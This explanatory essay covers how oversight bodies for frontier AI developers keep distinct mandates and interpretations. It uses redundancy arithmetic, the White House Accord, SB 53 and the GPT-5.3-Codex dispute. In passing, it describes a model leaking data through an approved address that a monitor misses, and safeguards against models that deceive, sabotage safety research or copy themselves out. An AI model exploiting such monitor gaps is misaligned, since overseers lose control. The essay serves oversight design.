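# How independent oversight bodies for AI developers keep distinct mandates and interpretations

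## Internal reviewers, external auditors and regulators: who they are and what each may decide

Several kinds of overseer check frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, at once. Internal reviewers are employees who review what their colleagues build and how they guard it. External auditors are outside organisations that examine the same models under contract, with access to non-public information. Regulators are government bodies that can legally demand documents and testimony.

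These overseers often work from the same evidence and the same texts, such as a developer's safety framework, in which the company publishes its risk thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. The thresholds contain words like "substantial" and "significant", which careful people can interpret differently. Overseers who interpret these words independently may catch one another's mistakes, but they are less likely to do so if they all adopt the same interpretation. An oversight system therefore needs to keep their interpretations separate while still letting someone decide.

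### The three kinds of body

Internal reviewers are employees or board members of the developer who do not run the work they check. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company staff. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Internal reviewers can open files and question colleagues as far as the company lets them, but a group that only recommends can't stop a release that the leadership wants. Much therefore depends on whom they report to. Governance Authority's *Internal Audit Independence*, a glossary entry for compliance staff, distinguishes independence, which comes from reporting lines such as a direct line to the board, from objectivity,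 which is an auditor's unbiased mindset. Without such a reporting line, even an unbiased reviewer may be unable to get a finding past her manager.

An external auditor is an outside organisation that assesses a developer using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into verifying the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. For example, Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models as an embedded evaluator, with staff working inside the company and access close to an employee's. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR, a non-profit evaluator in talks with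 Anthropic about similar work, would use its own funds and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

An external auditor can compel very little, whoever pays for the audit. It sees only what its contract entitles it to see. Brundage and colleagues note that the public can rarely read these contracts and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. If a developer refuses a request, the auditor can record the refusal, publish it if the contract allows, or resign. The auditor answers to its client under the contract and, less formally, to everyone who relies on its reports.

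A regulator is a public body with legal power over developers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 30 September 2026. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece hostile to the companies, reports that the investigation concerns their disclosure and containment practices in a series of incidents with AI agents, and that the commission plans to issue civil investigative demands and compel executives to testify. These demands are formal orders for documents, written answers or testimony. If a recipient refuses, the commission can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Public money pays the commission's staff, who answer to Congress and the courts.

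AI Central reports that the commission also wants testimony from METR, which audited several of the incidents. If that is right, a regulator can use an auditor's working papers as evidence, and may pick up the auditor's interpretation of a rule from them.

A government office is not a regulator merely because it deals with developers. The White House AI task force agrees dates with companies but cannot penalize a company that misses one.

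### Mandate, reading, finding and binding decision

People often say an auditor "decided" something when they could mean any of four things. A body's mandate is the written statement of which questions it must answer, with what powers and for whom. Its reading is its interpretation of what the mandate, a rule or a threshold requires. Its finding is its conclusion about the facts after applying that reading to the evidence. A binding decision is one that others must obey in a given case, even if they disagree with the reading behind it.

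Suppose a safety framework requires a company to strengthen security before its next training run once a model "substantially speeds up AI research". Everyone agrees that coding takes up half the hours in a research project and that the model makes coding four times as fast. A project then needs 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the hours it used to, so research as a whole goes 1.6 times as fast. A new model that would have taken the company twelve months to produce now takes seven and a half.

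The internal team takes "AI research" to mean the whole research programme and "substantially" to mean at least a doubling. On that reading, the company is still below the threshold. The external auditor thinks a doubling in the speed of any major research task is enough, and coding speed has quadrupled. The regulator is concerned with warning time, so it reads "substantially" as fast enough that the next model would arrive before the safeguards it needs, which take nine months to build. All three readings are defensible, and whether they lead to the same conclusion depends on the facts. In every row below, the model makes coding four times as fast.

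| Facts | Internal team: whole programme at least twice as fast | External auditor: any major task at least twice as fast | Regulator: next model arrives before its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding is half the hours; safeguards take 9 months | Not crossed (1.6 times) | Crossed (4 times) | Crossed (7.5 months against 9) |
| Coding is half the hours; safeguards take 6 months | Not crossed (1.6 times) | Crossed (4 times) | Not crossed (7.5 months against 6) |
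| Coding is three quarters of the hours; safeguards take 9 months | Crossed (about 2.3 times) | Crossed (4 times) | Crossed (about 5 months against 9) |

When coding fills three quarters of the hours, the three bodies report the same finding even though each holds a different reading, so their conclusions alone would not reveal the disagreement. Two bodies with the same reading can also reach different findings because one of them timed the coding badly. They can settle that dispute by timing it again, but more timing won't settle whether "research" means the programme or the task.

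Someone still has to decide whether the training run goes ahead. Suppose the company's rules leave this to the board, and the board adopts the internal team's reading and lets the run start. The company's staff must act on that decision, but the auditor needn't rewrite its report to match, just as a dissenting judge needn't change her mind when outvoted. A regulator with the right statutory power could order a halt, and the board would have to obey even if it disagreed.

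### Consolidation of interpretation

In a variant of this example, the company's contract with the auditor defines the threshold as a doubling of the whole research programme, and the regulator, which is short of staff, accepts the auditor's report as proof of compliance. With the other facts unchanged, all three bodies now report that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. This is consolidation of interpretation, in which several bodies still exist but all apply one body's reading. It can happen, as here, without anyone lying or taking a bribe.

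The number of organisations is a poor measure of how many independent interpretations of a rule exist. After two audit firms merge, the new firm could still keep two teams that interpret the same rule separately and compare notes afterwards. Interpretations can also consolidate without a merger, as when five firms all work from one client's checklist.

Honest agreement between oversight bodies can look identical to consolidation from outside. Suppose three bodies each study the threshold, write down their reasons and conclude that it means a doubling of the whole programme. Their agreement is worth something because each could have concluded otherwise. If one body later changed its mind, the others would keep their view until somebody gave them a reason to drop it. Under consolidation, they would follow, perhaps without noticing that anything had changed.

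Capture is distinct from consolidation and occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests, or adopt the views, of those it oversees. Capture can produce consolidation, but so can a respected auditor whose interpretation everyone else, including the developer, finds it convenient to adopt. A legislature may also deliberately write a single definition into law so that every company faces the same test. Whether that is wise depends on the costs and benefits.

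Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to define their own metrics and criteria "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". This would let external auditors form their own interpretations.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page long, is the most prominent current attempt to combine several overseers in one design. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. (That day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos among the White House guests that day who didn't sign.

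The signatories described four layers of controls and audits, according to the National Law Review. First, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models hacking into systems or otherwise gaining unintended access. Second, an internal team should determine whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection mechanisms operate as intended. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from the internal team and the external auditor and make sure the company addresses their findings.

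The Accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, penalty, certification process or supervising agency. Trump called it "morally binding", but Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that it has no legal weight and uses the word "should" for the four layers. The signatories wrote that it may make sense, over time, to turn the steps into laws or regulations, but the design currently includes no regulator. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the pact a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. State and EU laws apply to developers separately.

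Large companies commonly organise risk control in what the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, calls the Three Lines Model, last updated in 2020. The first line is the staff who run the business and are responsible for its risks, such as the loan officers in a bank. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists, who help the first line manage those risks and also monitor and challenge its work, but are still part of management. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of both and is accountable to the board, so a manager can't easily suppress its findings. External auditors and regulators are outside the company and the three lines.

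The Three Lines Model has two sets of internal checkers, but the Accord has only one internal team, and it is unclear which set the team resembles. Its reports go to the board committee, as internal audit's would. But summaries published within days of the signing, by people with no stake in the answer, already differ on what the team must do about problems. According to the National Law Review, it determines whether the company is remedying them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it should ensure that the company addresses them. That is closer to management's job, and the team would end up auditing repairs for which it was responsible. A company that forms such a team should state in writing whether the team is to check repairs or ensure they are made.

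An external auditor who assesses whether controls operate "as intended" is judging them by the developer's intentions, and can miss failures the controls weren't designed to catch. Suppose a company builds a monitor to catch a model contacting unknown internet addresses. The monitor catches every attempt, but the model leaks data through an address on the approved list. An auditor who checks only whether the monitor operated as intended will report that it did. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a company against its own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. Under the Accord, the signatories write the policies and have agreed to meet regularly to develop the best practices, so an auditor who takes both as given will have little left to interpret.

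The Accord also doesn't settle how deep an audit must go. The National Law Review points out that it contains no testing method, reporting requirement or duty to publish. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how audits differ in depth. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, which isn't yet feasible, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. A signatory could meet its commitment under the Accord with an audit at the lowest level.

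The Accord also doesn't say who the auditors will be. It sets no qualifications or test of independence and gives the government no role in selecting or approving them. People disagree sharply about what independence would mean. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on 18 September saying that evaluators inside AI companies should, at a minimum, not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have no other significant commercial business with them and take no payment that depends on their findings. Trump administration officials have had a different concern, so a firm could satisfy one group and not the other. Eastland reports that the officials distrust many safety evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development, and that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".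 Critics including Sacks have also questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Opinions of the overall design also differ. The National Law Review sees a possible middle way, since a duty to have working controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules that the next generation of models makes obsolete. AI Central argues that every signatory already has all four layers, so the Accord requires nothing new of them now and would burden smaller rivals if Congress later made it law. It gives no company-by-company evidence for this, and having a safety team or commissioning an occasional evaluation is less than having a standing auditor who reports to an independent board committee. The worry about who writes the rules is harder to dismiss, because if Congress adopted standards that the six companies had drafted, every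 developer would have to follow those companies' interpretation.

The Accord had no deadlines when it was signed. It got its first deadlines on 3 December 2026, when members of the White House task force met the signatories. According to CNA (2026), the White House statement gives two dates.

- By 31 December 2026 the companies are to have set up an internal team and engaged an outside auditor "to monitor model safety". By the same day they are to announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
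- By 31 January 2027 they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review its compliance with the Accord.

These were still the current dates on 4 December, when Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a report by the news site Semafor that again called the Accord nonbinding. The wording of the auditors' role matters because monitoring model safety is a wider job than checking whether controls operate as intended, and a contract signed in December could follow either version. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. Auditors that use that month to write down what they think adequate controls would be can then compare the standards with their own view. Otherwise, they will probably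 just apply the standards.

The task force has its own 120-day window, which began when it adopted its charter on 15 October and ends in mid-February 2027, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It has commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas of AI risk. One of them, "model control and accountability", overlaps heavily with the work of the Accord's auditors.

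## When separate readings catch more errors, and what they cost

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued against merging bodies just because their work overlaps. Merging is often a reformer's first instinct when several bodies interpret one threshold, because the arrangement looks wasteful. Landau begins with an emergency landing he experienced as a passenger. The rudder was faulty, and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau attributes an airliner's reliability to its redundancy, meaning it has more than one way to do the things that matter.

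Landau thought public administration had the opposite ideal. In passages quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), he describes reformers who want every unit to fit precisely with the others and none to overlap, which works only if every unit is perfectly reliable. He preferred the mathematician John von Neumann's 1956 result that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that several identical machines receive the same data, and the operator accepts whatever answer most of them give. Landau concluded that a few extra units can make failure many times rarer, but he conceded that the cost of a nearly fail-safe system might be prohibitive.

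Overlap can also expose errors that a body wouldn't find in its own work. Acquisition Talk gives the example of the US Defense Department, which was paying over $400 million for an average rocket launch. The department didn't learn that a launch could cost under $100 million until SpaceX built a competing rocket. Similarly, an auditor that interprets "AI research" too narrowly could miss its mistake if nobody else has interpreted the phrase.

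These gains depend on the bodies making errors independently, so that one body's mistake doesn't make another more likely to make the same one. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes an illustration by the political scientist Jonathan Bendor. If a car has two brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred, as long as a fault in one circuit doesn't impair the other.

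### The arithmetic of three overseers

Suppose three bodies review every model release, and any one of them can stop it. Each misses 20% of real problems and wrongly flags 10% of safe releases. The inputs here and in the later calculations are invented for illustration.

Suppose each of the three bodies misses 20% of problems. If their errors are independent, all three miss a problem in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. Now suppose that half the time all three apply one body's reading and make the same mistakes. In those cases, their three reports catch no more problems than one would, so they miss 20%. Overall they miss (0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 0.8%) = 10.4%, thirteen times as many as when their errors are always independent.

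Independent bodies also raise more false alarms between them. A safe release goes ahead only if none of the three objects, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so they stop the other 27.1%. If two of the three must object, they stop only 2.8% of safe releases. But a problem then gets through whenever at least two bodies miss it, which happens in 10.4% of cases. (It is a coincidence that this matches the earlier figure.)

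| Arrangement | Real problems that get through | Safe releases that the bodies stop |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 10% |
| Three independent bodies, any one can stop a release | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Three bodies that share a reading half the time, any one can stop a release | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| Three independent bodies, two must object | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three bodies that share a reading half the time, two must object | 15.2% | 6.4% |

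Letting any one body stop a release makes sense when a missed problem could be catastrophic and a false alarm delays the release by a few weeks. If false alarms do serious harm and most missed problems are easy to fix after release, requiring two objections may be better. Under either rule, more problems get through when the bodies share a reading. Sharing a reading also reduces false alarms when any one body can stop a release, so a developer might sincerely see consolidation as an improvement.

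### Common-cause error

A common-cause error is a mistake that several checkers all make because they share a source, method or assumption. Downer's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when a guidance computer shut down after producing a number too big for it to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which failed the same way a few milliseconds later. Three overseers who take their definition of a threshold from the same contract have a similar weakness.

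Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, points out that redundancy cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. In the example where three bodies share a reading half the time, that limit is 10%. Two bodies would miss 12% of problems, three would miss 10.4% and four about 10.1%, so the fourth adds almost nothing. Keeping three bodies but cutting the shared cases from a half to a quarter would reduce misses to 5.6%. An oversight budget may therefore do more good if it is spent on separating the existing bodies than on adding another.

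Jones reports that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. If our three overseers shared a tenth of their errors, they would miss about 2.7% of problems, more than three times the figure for full independence. Jones's figure is an engineering estimate, and people who read one another's reports may share many more errors than machines do. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, separating the units, and avoiding shared control, power or location. For overseers, this could mean different test methods, separate funding, and interpretations written before anyone sees the developer's draft.

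Independence is hard to verify. Downer explains that engineers can take two parts that each fail once in 10,000 trials, multiply the rates, and claim that both will fail together once in 100 million, a figure they could hardly confirm in a laboratory. A board that receives three clean reports can make the same mistake if it treats them as three independent pieces of evidence without asking where each body got its interpretation.

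Downer also notes that engineers can't simply duplicate the mechanism that decides which of several redundant parts to trust, because something would then have to choose between the duplicates. In AI oversight, this role belongs to the person or board that weighs the reports and makes the decision. If they misunderstand an auditor's objection, they may still approve the release, however independent the auditor is.

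### Overseers who rely on one another

People, unlike backup computers, might work less carefully when they know that others are doing the same task. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models this possibility using game theory, the mathematical study of how people act when their results depend on one another's choices. In the model, a political leader chooses how many agencies will handle a task, and the agencies, which may not share the leader's aims, choose their own policies or levels of effort. Each agency can then free-ride, leaving the demanding work to the others in the hope that they will do it.

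An auditor can be strongly tempted to be less careful when other bodies check the same work. Suppose a careful review misses 20% of problems and a careless one misses 40%. An auditor working alone catches 20 more problems per hundred by being careful. If two other careful bodies are also checking and errors are independent, the auditor's care lowers the share of problems that all three miss from 1.6% to 0.8%, so it prevents only 0.8 misses per hundred problems. An auditor that cares only about whether a problem gets past everyone then has one twenty-fifth as much reason to be careful. One remedy is to judge each body on the problems it missed itself, even when another body caught them.

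Three bodies can still catch more errors than one, even if they free-ride on each other. If each becomes careless and misses 40% of errors, but their misses remain independent, together they miss 6.4%. That is eight times the 0.8% they would miss if they were careful, but less than the 20% that one careful body would miss. Each would have to miss more than about 58% for the three to do worse than one careful body.

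The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that proposals to post more guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could reduce security. In passages that Farnam Street quotes, he calls free-riding "social shirking" and identifies two other dangers.

One danger is that an added part can itself cause a disaster. Sagan gives the example of an airliner on which 40% of engine failures destroy all the other engines too, for example by starting a fire. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing (an unrealistic figure that keeps the sums simple), an aircraft with one engine loses all power 10% of the time. With two engines the figure falls to 8.2%, but with three it rises to 11.5%, because there are more engines that could start a fire. Extra auditors can add risk in a similar way, because each one with nearly as much access as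 an employee is another organisation from which someone could steal a model or leak a dangerous test result.

The other danger is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they trust the backup. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after both rubber O-rings sealing a joint in its booster rocket stiffened in the cold and failed. Managers at the rocket's manufacturer had at first supported postponing the launch, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring. Others explain the decision by pressure to launch or by NASA's gradual acceptance of known faults, so the case doesn't prove Sagan's theory. Still, an AI company's board could ask whether it would approve the same release if the external auditor had never looked at it.

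The size of these effects is disputed. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much Sagan's result depends on his assumptions about shirking. Sagan assumes a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. If each added guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the whole force becomes much more effective than it ever does in Sagan's version and never collapses. With a 5% reduction, the force comes close to 100% effectiveness. Bunn knew of no public data that would settle which assumption was right.

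Adding people can also make each person more effective. Some guards told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned, and Bunn thinks a larger force would be more likely to fight. Similarly, an auditor might find it easier to object to an important client if another auditor were likely to object too. Bunn recommends measuring these effects in mock attacks designed by people outside the guard force. The equivalent for AI overseers would be to plant known problems in test evidence and compare how many each body finds when it works alone and when it knows that others are checking.

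*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a security system whose managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. The managers' ability to supervise doesn't grow with the force, so infiltrators can join more easily, and security improves at first and then declines. In the simulation, shirking wastes resources and makes infiltration more damaging, while overcompensation doesn't cause a decline by itself but leaves the system vulnerable to one. Ghaffarzadegan based these relationships on Sagan's hypotheses, so the results show what would follow if Sagan were right and aren't independent evidence that he is. The results still give a developer reason to expand its vetting and security staff before it admits more evaluators.

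### Cost, legal uncertainty and forum shopping

Separate interpretations cost money because each body needs experts, computing time and staff at the developer to answer its questions. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that redundancy among public bodies in China was associated with higher compliance costs for private contractors in partnerships with government. The relationship was curved, so each additional body may not cost the same as the last. An AI developer would face different rules, but it too would have to answer similar questions several times.

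Overlap can also leave companies unsure whose rules apply. The Federalist Society's event notice *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes a federal court case between two US agencies, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, over which had jurisdiction. Until a court settles such a dispute, a company may have to satisfy both agencies or guess which will win.

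Forum shopping means that a developer chooses the body most likely to give the answer it wants. How much damage this does depends on who must agree. If any one body can stop a release, a developer gains little by finding a lenient one, since the others can still object. But suppose the developer needs approval from only one of three independent bodies and can keep asking until it gets it. With the same 20% miss rate, all three catch a dangerous model 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the time, so 48.8% of dangerous models get through, compared with 20% with a single body. A developer could achieve much the same by consulting several auditors privately and hiring the one whose interpretation it preferred.

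### The case for one authoritative interpreter

These drawbacks are a serious argument for giving one body the final say on what a threshold means. A company planning an expensive training run needs to know in advance which results would require it to stop. It can learn this from past rulings if a single body interprets the threshold. If three bodies do, the company may have to meet the strictest interpretation any of them might adopt, or risk spending money on a run that one of them later blocks.

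Separate readings can also lead to unequal treatment. Suppose two companies build models that speed up research equally, but one company's auditor applies the "any major task" reading from the earlier example and the other's applies the "whole programme" reading. The first auditor could report that the threshold has been crossed while the second reports that it hasn't. Only the first company would then have to delay its next model, even though the evidence and the rule are the same for both. That is unfair to the company that waits, and it rewards companies for choosing lenient auditors.

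A single interpreter also makes it clear whom to blame. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site advises giving each task or decision to only one person or committee, because shared responsibility lets people overlook a task or deliberately dodge it. Large organisations can't always do this, so the site recommends a clear procedure for assigning tasks and for handling problems the assigned staff can't solve.

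A single body might also be more accurate, because it could spend the money that would otherwise support three. Suppose the combined budget paid for better staff and tests, which halved the miss rate to 10% and left false alarms at 10%. That body would miss slightly fewer problems than three bodies that share a reading half the time, and it would wrongly stop 10% of safe releases instead of 18.6%. But it would miss far more problems than three independent bodies, so the comparison depends on how independent the three would be.

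Legal scholars who defend overlapping authority reply that agencies can coordinate without merging. Jacob Gersen's *Designing Agencies* (2011) treats jurisdiction as part of an agency's design, and a legislature can deliberately give two agencies power over the same subject. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi have studied how to manage the resulting overlap. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, their work covers theories of why Congress divides authority, including models in which Congress benefits from the overlap. Agencies that share authority can consult one another, agree on who will do what, or issue joint rules, while each keeps its own legal powers.

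Such coordination is common. *Uncovering Coordinated Interagency Adjudication* (2015) finds that US agencies coordinate decisions on individual cases in immigration and customs, employment, domestic security, and health and safety. The article also warns that this raises questions about jurisdiction and the rule of law. A company may reasonably want to know which agency decided its case and where to appeal.

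AI oversight bodies could avoid much of the duplicated work by coordinating. The developer could give every body the same evidence on the same day, and the bodies could share a timetable and interview staff together. Each would write down its interpretation before seeing the others'. Sharing evidence could still lead them all to the same error, since a test the developer left out would be missing for everyone. Each body would therefore also need the right to ask for more evidence.

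Coordination only partly resolves the worries about predictability and equal treatment. Developers can plan if one body makes the binding decisions and publishes the interpretation it uses, even if other bodies publicly disagree. But developers will then follow that interpretation, and the other bodies will prevent harm only when they persuade the deciding body or the developer to act differently. Giving each body a veto would make disagreement more powerful but bring back the uncertainty.

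### When a second reading is worth buying

Whoever pays for oversight can compare the harm a second body would prevent with the burden it would add. Suppose the first body misses 20% of dangerous releases and objects to 10% of safe ones. A second body has the same error rates and can also stop a release. In half of cases it shares the first body's reading and reaches the same verdict, and in the other half it errs independently. The second body would then catch a problem the first missed in 0.5 × 20% × 80% = 8% of dangerous releases, and would stop 0.5 × 90% × 10% = 4.5% of safe releases that the first would have allowed.

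Suppose also that 5% of proposed releases have a real problem, that releasing one of these does $2 billion of harm, and that stopping a safe release costs $20 million. On average, the second body prevents 5% × 8% × $2 billion = $8 million of harm per release and causes 95% × 4.5% × $20 million, or about $0.9 million, in needless delay. The net benefit is about $7.1 million per release, so the second body is worth hiring if it charges $3 million per release.

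The second body is worth less if the two bodies are less independent. If they share a reading 90% of the time, the net benefit falls to about $1.4 million, less than half the fee. With these figures, the second body is worth its fee only if the two share a reading less than about 79% of the time. A body that can only advise is also worth less. If the board acts on half its objections, the net benefit falls from $7.1 million to about $3.6 million, which barely covers the fee. A 0.1% chance that the new body leaks something and causes $2 billion of harm would subtract another $2 million, leaving the benefit below the fee.

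Before signing a contract, the buyer can estimate how much two bodies overlap by giving both the same past cases, including some with problems that came to light later. Each body should write its interpretation and findings without seeing the other's. The two may agree because the evidence is clear or because they share an interpretation, so the buyer should count how often the second body caught the problem in cases the first got wrong. If it rarely did, the money might be better spent improving the first body's tests.

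The value of separate readings may also differ from one task to another. Camacho and Glicksman (2019) argue in *The Functions of Overlapping Pollution Control Federalism* that people who assess overlap between federal and state environmental agencies have neglected the value of considering each regulatory function separately. An AI developer might need two bodies to judge independently whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but only one office to collect incident reports, provided that both bodies can inspect the original reports.

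## Writing the mandates: which question each body answers and whose reading binds

A mandate has to grant the right to interpret rules separately from the power to make a binding decision. American constitutional lawyers have argued for two centuries about how far to separate the two, because Congress, the president and the courts all have to interpret the same constitution to do their jobs.

### Departmentalism and judicial supremacy

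Departmentalism is the view that each branch of the US government interprets the constitution for itself when it uses its own powers. On this view, a court's judgment binds the parties to the case, but its reasoning doesn't bind Congress or the president in later decisions. Thomas Jefferson acted on this view as president when he pardoned several newspapermen convicted under the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government. He thought the act unconstitutional. In an 1804 letter to Abigail Adams, he granted that the judges, who believed the act was valid, had a right to pass sentence, but he claimed the same freedom to act on his own reading when he used the pardon power. Nobody had to settle who was right about the act, because sentencing and pardoning were separate powers.

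The best argument for departmentalism is that it lets others correct a bad reading. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the federal territories. Abraham Lincoln accepted that the judgment bound the parties to the lawsuit but refused to treat it as a rule for the whole government. In 1862 he signed a law banning slavery in the territories. If the Court's reading had bound every branch, Congress would have had to wait for the Court to overrule the decision or for the states to ratify an amendment.

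Judicial supremacy is the opposing view that the Supreme Court's interpretations bind everyone, not only the parties to a case. Lawyers associate it with *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958). Four years earlier, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Court had held that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Arkansas officials claimed that *Brown* didn't bind them, and the governor sent the National Guard to keep nine Black pupils out of a Little Rock high school. The school board later asked to postpone desegregation for two and a half years. All nine justices refused and declared that the Court's interpretation bound state officials. If *Brown* had protected only the families who brought it, officials everywhere else could have delayed desegregation by making each family file its own lawsuit.

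The two examples differ in who claimed the right to interpret. Jefferson and the judges each held a power that the other lacked. The Arkansas officials were the people the rule restrained, and an AI developer is in their position. It may argue for its own reading of a threshold, but if it could act on that reading despite a binding decision, the threshold would not restrain it. An auditor can publish a dissent without weakening the threshold, because the decision still takes effect. A sensible set of mandates can therefore let each overseer keep its own interpretation, as departmentalism does, and still require the developer to obey whichever body has the power to decide.

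### Courts and agencies after Loper Bright

A legislature has to decide how much weight a regulator's reading will carry in court. For forty years, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that it administered, under the doctrine named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen had objected to a federal rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The statute didn't clearly authorize this charge. The Court held that judges must use independent judgment about what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's view, especially if it is well reasoned, but they no longer have to accept it just because the statute is ambiguous.

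Justice Elena Kagan objected in her *Loper Bright* dissent that agencies often understand the subject better than judges do. For example, a judge is unlikely to know better than scientists at the Food and Drug Administration when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a law on biological drugs. A phrase like "long-range autonomy" raises the same difficulty. Under the majority's ruling, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and the courts then check only that the agency stays within the limits of that power. A legislature that wants specialists to decide what a threshold means should therefore write that power into the statute. *Loper Bright* governs federal courts, and state courts follow their own rules when they interpret state law.

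### When the developer writes the text

AI developers often write the texts their overseers use to judge them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives these texts legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The law lists the topics a large developer's safety framework must cover and leaves the content to the developer. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the framework must address how the company assesses whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses third parties to check both, and how its internal governance ensures staff carry out the policies. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in property damage. The company chooses its own thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers.

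The company must follow the framework it publishes and may not make misleading statements about its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The company must review the framework every year and may change it at other times, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

No outside body has to check whether the company complied. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, published while the bill was before the legislature, reported that lawmakers had just removed a requirement for third-party audits. Catching a violation would therefore depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Transformer also expected the published policies to help judges and juries in later lawsuits decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development.

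### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards at this level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without those safeguards.

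OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous. Readers could take this wording to mean that any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity required the safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

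Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI's reading does fit the danger, since a model trying to copy itself out of the company would probably need to work alone for a long time to succeed. But the company gave its clarification in the document announcing the release, when a stricter reading would have put it in breach.

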